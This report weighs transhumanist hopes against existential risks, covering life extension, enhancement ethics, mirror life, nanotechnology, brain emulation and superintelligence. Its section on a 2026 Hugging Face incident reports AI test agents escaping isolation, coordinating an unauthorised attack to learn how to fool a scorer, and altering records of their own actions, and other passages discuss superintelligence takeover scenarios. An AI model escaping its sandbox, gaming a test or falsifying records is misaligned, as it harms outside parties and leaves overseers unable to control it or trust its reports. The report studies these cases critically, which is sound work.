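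Bostrom gives no date for a cure for aging, but the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey has argued that many people now alive might not need a complete one. Suppose a treatment gives a healthy 60-year-old another 20 years. Researchers then have 20 years to develop a better treatment, and if they keep succeeding, she never reaches the age at which her treatments fail. De Grey calls the necessary rate of progress "escape velocity". *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair tried to reassure Leon Kass, a bioethicist who opposes radical life extension, by saying that medicine might lengthen life by only a modest amount, perhaps 30%. Kass answered that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed with him.

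In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more detailed forecast. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He forecasts the five to ten years after such a system exists. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Scientists had known of the CRISPR sequences in bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that this bacterial defence against viruses could be used to edit genes in general. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments on cells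 and animals take time however clever the experimenter is.

Amodei concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expects this to eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150. He calls these forecasts guesses, and adds in a footnote that people might not know within the decade whether they had doubled lifespan. He repeated the lifespan forecast at Davos in January 2025. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he made it conditional on the belief that biologists would double the lifespan in a hundred years without AI. Amodei has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, and he acknowledges that companies praising its benefits can sound like propagandists.

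In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to start reaching longevity escape velocity around the early 2030s.

### What the evidence on ageing supports

Amodei defends the figure of 150 years partly by extrapolation. Average life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so a second doubling would continue the trend. He admits that slowing ageing will require different methods from preventing early deaths, but he expects scientists to find a way to keep the trend going.

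Recent demographic evidence makes this extrapolation look weak. Life expectancy in rich countries rose by about 30 years in the 20th century, or three years a decade, but *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues, 2024) found that such gains had slowed. The study used national vital statistics from the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Between 1990 and 2019, average life expectancy still rose but the maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The German medical journal sportärztezeitung reports the study's estimate that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted the slowdown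 in 1990, which makes it harder to dismiss as a pattern noticed afterwards.

Gains in life expectancy get smaller as more people survive to old age, because preventing a death at that point adds fewer years. Suppose one baby in ten dies at birth and everyone else lives to 80. Life expectancy is 72, and saving the babies raises it to 80. If doctors then cure a disease that kills one 80-year-old in ten, and each of those patients lives another five years, life expectancy rises by only six months. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2003 that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six to seven years, which he took as a reason to work on ageing itself.

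Olshansky and colleagues consider radical life extension implausible unless medicine can substantially slow biological ageing. Their data come from populations with ordinary medicine, so the data cannot show what a treatment for ageing would do. Advocates make the same point. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that an industry that treats the causes of ageing should achieve much more than one that treats its symptoms. It also concedes that such therapies were not yet in widespread clinical use.

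The encouraging results come from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025) reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. It also describes work on clearing out old, damaged cells and on reprogramming, which resets adult cells towards a younger state and has lengthened the remaining lives of aged animals. Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that animals have no fixed limit to their lifespan, because treatments that slow their ageing both postpone disease and extend maximum lifespan. He thinks the human record of 122 years has lasted because doctors treat diseases one at a time and have not yet tried to slow ageing itself.

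There is much less evidence from people. Partial reprogramming switches on the relevant genes only for a short time, so that cells become younger without losing their identity as skin or nerve cells. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that regulators had cleared it to test the method in people with damaged optic nerves. A small safety trial in the eye can show whether the treatment harms patients and perhaps whether it helps their sight, but not whether it extends life. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that doctors could reprogram cells throughout a human body without serious side effects.

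Nobody has shown that any treatment extends the maximum human lifespan, let alone doubles it. Proving directly that one did would take decades, because a trial would have to follow healthy adults until they died. Amodei therefore thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows within months or years whether a person is ageing more slowly. His forecast could still come true, but it depends on treatments that do not yet exist, and the 20th-century trend gives it little support.

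### Greater intelligence and a wider emotional range

Claims about the mind are harder to test because it is less clear what would count as success. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) describes someone on their 170th birthday who speaks a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no present human could have. They invent new art forms and hear music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Bostrom argues that such a life would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive, but he does not predict that anyone will live like this, or by when.

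Bostrom's case for greater intelligence rests on the preferences of people who already have a lot of it. A gifted musician usually wants to become still more musical, and often works harder at it than someone with little talent. Extra ability doesn't seem to lose its appeal as people gain more of it, whereas an extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He thinks it would be strange if every improvement up to the present human maximum were worth having and none beyond it were. He notes, however, that people may become highly skilled because they wanted the skill unusually badly to begin with. Their continued enthusiasm would then reflect their original desires more than the value of the skill.

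Emotional enhancement is even harder to define. Bostrom suggests that posthumans might have valuable emotions that humans lack the brain structures to feel, much as young children cannot understand romantic love. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, proposes in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, which he expects to take around a thousand years. People would still need feelings to guide them, so he would replace the scale from pain to pleasure with degrees of well-being. For example, touching a hot stove would feel good, but less good than letting go of it. Bostrom takes this idea seriously but takes no position on whether such minds are possible.

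Amodei expects AI to make it possible to cure or prevent most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, within his five-to-ten-year timeframe. Conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy, may be harder. He also hopes AI will help with everyday anger and anxiety, and give people more of the moments of love, beauty or inspiration that they now experience rarely. These last hopes are less speculative than Bostrom's, because some people already have such experiences and the task would be to make them more common.

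Kurzweil goes much further than Amodei. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and, by 2045, to have merged with AI and become a million times more intelligent. No existing intelligence test could measure such an increase, so it is unclear what would confirm the forecast.

### Emulated minds and abundance

Uploading would bring some benefits that biological enhancement could not. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom says that uploads could keep backup copies of themselves, travel as information at the speed of light, and live in virtual reality or through a robot body. A person with a backup could survive the destruction of the computer running her, if the restored copy really is her. Amodei considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle but doubts that even powerful AI would achieve it within ten years.

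Material abundance is the easiest hope to measure in money. Amodei's "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. If income per person starts at his figure of about $2,000 and grows at that rate, it reaches about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is about $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years, or longer if the population grows.

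Amodei adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake present American income, which he puts at about $75,000. Only a country that starts at about $12,000 or more could reach that level in ten years, and many developing countries are far below that. Even the growth he describes for sub-Saharan Africa would be extraordinary, since the fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10% a year in the late 20th century. He says it will not happen by default, and that he is less confident about poverty than about inventing new medicines.

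Wealth on this scale might leave people with little they need to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom points out that advanced technology could make many leisure activities as unnecessary as jobs. If a pill kept people perfectly fit, for example, nobody would need to exercise. He thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they value for their own sake, and could set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. Amodei is less worried about a loss of meaning. He argues that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and he thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships. He finds it harder to say how people would earn a living once machines could do nearly everything more cheaply.

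### Whether posthuman life would be good, and whether it would be ours

Critics of enhancement often grant that people want longer lives and better minds, but deny that getting them would be good. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes Kass asking people to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". He argues that a limited life gives people a reason to take their choices seriously, and that the wish to go on indefinitely distracts them from living well. In his dragon fable, Bostrom gives these ideas to the king's pompous adviser on morality. He says he took the adviser's phrases mostly verbatim from real writers, and cites Kass.

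The parody is funny but does not answer the argument. Bostrom's better reply, in the 2008 paper, is that people closest to the end of a long life usually want to live longer. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time to be in excellent health. He also distrusts what people say about lifespan in the abstract. In one survey, only 27% wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% of the respondents said reaching that age would be worth a lifetime of careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking.

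These findings support the case for another healthy year at 90 better than the case for another 500 years. Kass could also reply that people can want more time and still have lived more seriously because their time was short. Bostrom accepts that what people want may not be good for them, and claims only to have raised a presumption in favour of longer life.

The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks people should appreciate their abilities, and their children's, as gifts they did not choose, and that the drive to redesign them shows a wish for mastery. Bostrom answers that he makes no claim about what the desire for enhancement expresses, only about whether the resulting life would be good. That is a fair defence of his thesis, but it does not answer Sandel's objection, because a society of healthy, brilliant people could still have lost its humility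 or its sympathy for those with bad luck.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a nature that all humans share, and that people who engineered themselves to be superior might claim superior rights. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that humans and posthumans can both have dignity, and that societies have already extended respect to groups they once excluded. Bostrom's 2008 paper assumes that both would have the same moral status. But Fukuyama's concern is how the powerful would behave, and an argument that posthumans ought to respect ordinary people does not show that they would.

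A different objection is that the life might be good but would belong to somebody else. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who could turn into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have the better life, but Bloggs would lose his memories, goals and personality, so he would gain nothing. The philosopher Walter Glannon thinks someone who lived for 200 years would also become a different person, because they would share too few memories and plans with their younger self. Bostrom replies that by this standard it would be bad for a child to grow up, since adults remember little of early childhood. He thinks people could remain themselves if they added new abilities gradually and by choice, and kept their memories and relationships. He admits it is less clear that they would remain themselves after radical changes to thought and emotion than after a longer life.

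Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, doubts that keeping one's identity would be enough. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable to human beings because of the kind of creature humans are, and that radical enhancement could destroy those goods even if it brought others. Bostrom had already discussed a similar objection, that a clover gains nothing by becoming a rhododendron. He answered that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about or would care about on reflection. Needing sleep, for example, gives a person no reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't need it.

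Sleep is an easy case, because few people value it for its own sake. Bostrom accepts that if Mr Bloggs cares above all about his marriage, and his wife badly wants him to stay human, becoming posthuman might be bad for him overall, but he treats Bloggs as an exception. Agar would say that nearly everyone has attachments of this kind, to a way of life if not to one person. The disagreement then depends partly on how many people would still endorse the change once they fully understood it.

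Even if Bostrom is right on all these points, he has shown only that some posthuman lives would be very good. He says that others would be wretched, and in the 2008 paper he deliberately sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society. He also assumes a society that suits its posthuman members about as well as present society suits humans, but he doesn't predict that such a society will arise. To weigh the hope of very good posthuman lives against the risk of extinction, we also need to know how likely those lives are.

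## The same technologies as threat and as promise

The posthuman lives that transhumanists hope for would depend on technologies that Bostrom also lists as sources of existential risk. Engineered biology, molecular nanotechnology, whole brain emulation and superintelligence each offer a large benefit and a route to catastrophe. If the benefits could be separated from the dangers, people could ban the dangerous part, and advocates of safety and of enhancement would have much less to disagree about. Separating them looks nearly possible for one branch of biology and hardest for superintelligence.

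### Engineered biology

Biologists can read, rewrite and synthesise genes, so they can repair a patient's cells or alter a virus. In 2002 Bostrom warned that a tyrant or terrorist might use this ability to make a "doomsday virus" that would stay hidden in its victims for a long time and then kill most of them.

Bostrom's main evidence was an accident that Australian researchers reported in 2001. They were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, but instead produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom took this to show that people can create a dangerous virus without meaning to, and that vaccines may not keep up with new viruses. The researchers had quickly published their work in the open literature, and he did not see how an open field of research could keep dangerous information from spreading, however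 grave the danger.

The accident supports these points better than it supports the idea of a doomsday virus. Mousepox does not infect people, and Bostrom reports only a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. A high death rate among laboratory mice also does not show how far a virus would spread outside the laboratory. To cause extinction, a virus would have to reach islands, remote villages and people who had isolated themselves.

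The same skills produce treatments. Many gene therapies use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR gene-editing treatment, for sickle cell disease. Vaccine makers designed the first Covid-19 vaccines from the virus's published genetic sequence. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented nearly 20 million deaths in its first year.

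These benefits are hard to have without any of the danger. A researcher who learns how to make a virus deliver a gene also learns something about altering viruses in general, and a published sequence is available to everyone, not only to vaccine makers. Governments can restrict particular experiments and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they cannot make the underlying knowledge useful only for medicine.

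The risks of mirror life are easier to separate from its benefits. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be made of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues concluded in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror organisms "should not be created" (quoted in *The story of mirror life*, 2025). The 38 authors included the biologists Jack Szostak and Craig Venter. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had previously regarded such organisms as a long-term scientific goal. Their warning is more credible because it opposed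 work that some of them had hoped to see done.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply inside a person, an animal or a plant without triggering the normal defences. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 299-page technical report that accompanied the *Science* article warns that such organisms could spread across the world, fatally infect humans and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

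Because no such organism exists, the argument rests on what biologists know about ordinary cells. A mirror bacterium would start with a disadvantage, since it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. British scientific advisers, cited in kz24.news' Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, also noted that a mirrored structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. Neither point is very reassuring, because the bacterium would need enough food only in some places, and many bacteria harm their hosts without entering their cells.

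In July 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND thinks governments must act before the first organism exists, because it may be impossible to contain afterwards. RAND recommends that the United States start by working with other scientific powers, especially China. kz24.news reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board also warned of potentially catastrophic consequences in 2026, and that specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the problem.

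Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, another RAND publication, says scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be difficult.

A ban on mirror organisms would do little harm to medicine. Individual mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends not to react to them, and the ban proposed in The Straits Times article would still allow research on useful ones. But scientists could eventually use some of the same molecules as components of a mirror cell. Some researchers might also ignore a ban. RAND suggests that they could reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism, or want a weapon.

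### AI help for laboratory novices

Biological work is harder to misuse because it takes practical skill. AI companies and governments worry that chatbots could supply some of that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience.

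For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless type of virus that gene therapists often use. Everyone could search the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

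Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to about 2.6 times that rate.

The chatbots seemed to help people make partial progress. In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and more of the group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the chatbot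 users considered the chatbots less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

This is moderately reassuring about how much mid-2025 chatbots could help beginners. It does not show how much later models would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and might benefit more from advice on what to make. On the other hand, a novice who finished every task would only have reproduced a known, harmless virus, which is very far from designing a pandemic virus.

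The trial measured a chatbot's ability to teach beginners these techniques. A chatbot that could do this reliably would be useful for training gene therapists, but the same ability would worry biosecurity experts.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is still a proposal. The American engineer Eric Drexler presented it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Living cells contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. Drexler proposed artificial machines, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and build a much wider range of things than ribosomes can. An assembler could make computer parts, strong materials or another assembler.

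Self-replicating machines could make goods very cheap because their numbers would grow so fast. Drexler imagined a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, as does each copy. After ten hours, the population would have doubled 36 times, to about 68 billion. In a factory, growth would stop when the supplies ran out, but Bostrom worried about robots the size of bacteria that could feed on dirt or living things, making the whole biosphere their supply. They might eat it, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight.

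Bostrom ranked an accident with nanobots as a much smaller risk than their deliberate misuse, because careful engineers could make an accident very unlikely. For example, they could make the nanobots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working.

Drexler also came to think that accidents were a smaller problem than weapons. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology does not require robots that can live and reproduce in the wild. A factory could use molecular machines fixed in place, and even make the parts for another factory, without being able to move around or feed itself. They thought weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more investment, and so deserved more attention.

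Safe factory designs do not protect against somebody who wants to cause harm. Bostrom thought a destructive robot would be much easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period when the world was vulnerable. Inspectors would have trouble finding the weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, they could be made without rare radioactive materials or large plants.

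Defences against terrorists would still leave the danger of an arms race between states. If each state gained by arming faster than its rival, both would keep building weapons. If each also gained by striking first, a crisis could turn into a war that threatened humanity. Bostrom added that an arms race could make accidents likely again. Engineers can design nuclear reactors that have no chance of destroying the planet, but states in an arms race built nuclear arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert.

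It is uncertain whether attack would be easier than defence, because nobody has designed either in detail. Robert Freitas, a specialist in proposals for medical nanorobots, calculated in 2000 that robots consuming the biosphere would give off a lot of heat. If they worked slowly enough to keep the heat from being obvious, they would need about 20 months, which would give people some time to respond. This estimate depends on how much energy the robots would use, and it would not apply to robots that only had to poison people.

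The matching promise is nanomedicine. Drexler imagined machines small enough to enter cells and repair damage, which might cure many diseases and help to reverse ageing. Bostrom suggested that nanomedicine might eventually end worries about biological weapons. Machines that could find and destroy any virus in the body would protect people against a new virus without the wait for a vaccine.

A nanofactory that contained no free-living robots could in principle make medical robots without the risk of runaway replication. But a factory versatile enough to do that could probably make weapons too. Better engineering could prevent accidental replication, but it would take inspections and treaties to prevent an arms race.

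As of 2026, nobody has built an assembler. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that one would never work, because its mechanical fingers would be too thick to handle individual atoms and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had not proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide chemical reactions without them. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to do.

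Some forms of nanotechnology already exist. Physicists can position single atoms on a surface, chemists can fold DNA into chosen shapes, and tiny particles of fat carry the genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines. None of these is a general-purpose factory or can copy itself. The self-replicating nanotechnology that Bostrom once considered the most likely cause of human extinction therefore remains much further away than dangerous biology or advanced AI.

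### Whole brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap keeps the three steps Bostrom described in 2005: scanning, interpretation and simulation. Interpretation includes estimating the strength of each connection between neurons, and the simulation includes a body and its surroundings as well as the brain.

An attraction of this method is that it might work before anyone understands how the brain produces thought. Researchers would need to understand the brain's components and copy their arrangement accurately, and the copy should then be able to think.

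Nobody knows how much detail the copy would need. The roadmap estimates that running a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second if neurons could be treated as simple units that send pulses to one another. The largest supercomputers of the 2020s can manage that. If the model also had to follow the electrical activity within each neuron's branches, it would need about 10²², or 10,000 times as many. Most people at the institute's 2007 workshop expected the necessary detail to lie between the simpler model and one that also includes the chemistry of the cell.

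Work on small animals shows how difficult interpretation can be. By 1986 biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but 40 years later nobody has an emulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it gives much less information about how strongly they affect one another or how their connections change with experience.

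The most impressive progress has been with fruit flies. In October 2024, FlyWire, a large collaboration, published a wiring map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a computer model of the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed most of the predictions tested.

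The model is still far from an uploaded fly. It treats all neurons as simple units with the same basic properties, and it leaves out hormones and learning. It can predict how some circuits respond, but it does not preserve anything a particular fly learned.

In 2025 another collaboration published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections. A human brain is more than a million times as large as that sample and has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse or human brain.

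Emulation could allow people to survive, provided that an emulation really is the original person. Emulations could not catch a biological virus, so a community of them might survive a pandemic that killed everybody else. They would still need electricity and working computers, and would have to maintain both without human help.

In Bostrom's threatening scenario, a person is successfully uploaded before anyone has built human-level AI, and the upload takes over the world. Running at 1,000 times normal speed, the uploaded person would have almost three years of thinking time each day to improve their own mind, and might soon invent weapons or nanotechnology that nobody else could match.

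Whether one person could get so far ahead depends partly on which step is solved last. If fast computers are already plentiful when scanning and interpretation succeed, the first upload could immediately run at high speed or as thousands of copies. If computing power is the last obstacle, the first upload might run slowly on the world's largest supercomputer, and rivals would have time to catch up. Carl Shulman and Sandberg made a similar point about human-level AI in a 2010 paper.

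The scenario's first assumption also looks doubtful in 2026, because AI is far ahead of brain emulation. An upload that arrived after superintelligent AI would find it much harder to outgrow everyone else.

This danger would be difficult to remove completely without losing the benefits of uploading. Copying protects an upload from accidents, but it also lets one person become a large workforce. A law could allow backups but forbid people to run several copies at once. To enforce it, governments would have to know what was running on every large computer.

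### Superintelligence

A superintelligence could be catastrophic if it had the wrong goals or served the wrong people. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem. He describes the error as treating a subgoal as a "supergoal". People want the answer because it is useful to them, and they would give it up to save their lives. If the programmers make the answer the machine's final goal, human lives count only when they help or hinder the calculation.

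A superintelligent machine would probably know that nobody wanted this, but it could understand what people want without having that as a goal, just as a fraudster can understand his victims' wishes very well. Bostrom also assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to overcome any human resistance, since a machine with the same bad goal and much less power would cause only a local accident.

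The second danger is that a small group uses the first superintelligence to impose its own values, which could happen even if the programmers made no mistake. Better methods of controlling AI would reduce the danger from wrong goals, but they would not stop this group and might help it by making its machine more dependable.

A takeover by the owners would be less likely if no system got far ahead of the others. Several companies or states with systems of similar strength could resist one another. But they would have reasons to hurry, which could make them careless about their systems' goals.

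Superintelligence differs from the other three technologies because it could help create them. Amodei's forecasts of rapid medical progress depend on AI systems doing most of the research. A superintelligence might also work out how to build an assembler or interpret a scan of a human brain. It could therefore be the fastest route to longer lives, nanomedicine and uploading, but it could also help somebody design a virus or a nanotechnological weapon.

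More limited programs can supply some of the benefits. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists without choosing experiments or operating a laboratory. Amodei assumes in his forecasts that AI will also choose experiments and operate laboratories. But a system that can carry out a long project by itself has many more opportunities to do something its owners did not authorise.

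### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps without waiting for instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents found ways around both restrictions, coordinated the attack by leaving messages in a shared software service, and took some private data.

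The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

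The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these. Many were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents found out how to produce the required answers anyway, but expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had obtained them properly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

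OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, and Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions. In both accounts, the agents prioritized a high score over the limits on their task.

Many agents recognised this in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Some noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, or that the attack was unauthorised, and then joined in. One stopped because its instructions were to attack only the test program, but continued when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. This supports the point that a machine can represent a rule correctly and still break it.

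Some agents declined to join after reading the board, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. But they were a minority and did not prevent the attack. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part.

OpenAI could probably have prevented the breach. The agents had weaker safeguards than the company's public products, and in later tests OpenAI found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. The company also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it was not monitoring these tests that way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its agents were breaking out of their testing environments.

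METR's investigation was limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, examined little outside the week of the attack, and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. Some agents had altered records of their own actions to deceive the scorer, so the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more extensive tampering.

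In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in which one of Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

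These cases are good evidence that present AI agents sometimes exceed their authority, but much weaker evidence about extinction. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents meant to hurt anyone. The agents operated on computers and did not control laboratories, factories or weapons. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, so its report cannot settle that question.

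Bostrom's argument requires both a bad goal and enough power to defeat humanity. The incident illustrates the first requirement on a small scale, since the agents pursued a score in ways that harmed other people. It also shows that many agents can together do what one probably could not. But Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on 19 July. By then, however, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

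Amodei expects the power of such groups to grow quickly. In September he warned that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports his warning alongside a series of American computer failures in November. A government minister had heard that superintelligence might be responsible, but investigations pointed to ordinary faults, such as a software bug and a router installation. Humanity could probably recover even from the attack Amodei describes. To threaten extinction, the agents would also need a way to kill people on a vast scale or to keep control permanently.

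| Technology | Route to catastrophe | Matching benefit | Can people have the benefit alone? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered biology | A designed pandemic or the spread of mirror bacteria | Gene therapy, vaccines and mirror-molecule drugs | Largely for mirror molecules, only partly for work on viruses | Treatments in use; mirror life perhaps ten to 50 years away |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Replicating weapons and arms races | Repair of cells and cheap goods | Safe factories could prevent accidents but might still make weapons | No assembler exists |
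| Whole brain emulation | One upload gains power over everyone else | Survival as software | Only if governments can limit speed and copying | Wiring map and simplified model of a fly's brain |
| Superintelligence | Wrong goals, or owners who seize power | Faster progress towards most other benefits | Limited programs could provide some of it | Not yet built; existing agents sometimes exceed their authority |

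## How likely the bad and the good outcomes are

Human extinction has never happened, and nobody has yet uploaded a person or doubled the human lifespan, so forecasters cannot estimate the probability of these events by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. A probability for such an event is a degree of belief, though some beliefs have better support than others. An estimate should fit the indirect evidence and be consistent with the same person's other estimates. It also deserves more trust if that person's past forecasts have proved accurate. The indirect evidence is fairly strong for natural dangers, but estimates for new technologies rest mostly on people's judgement.

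### The natural background

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together. This limit covers dangers that nobody has thought of, which would be left out if the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards were simply added up.

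Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, μ. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about one in 485 million, so that rate is very hard to believe. The probability would be one in ten if μ were 1 in 87,000 (ln 10 ÷ 200,000), and roughly one in a million if μ were 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If we count survival from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

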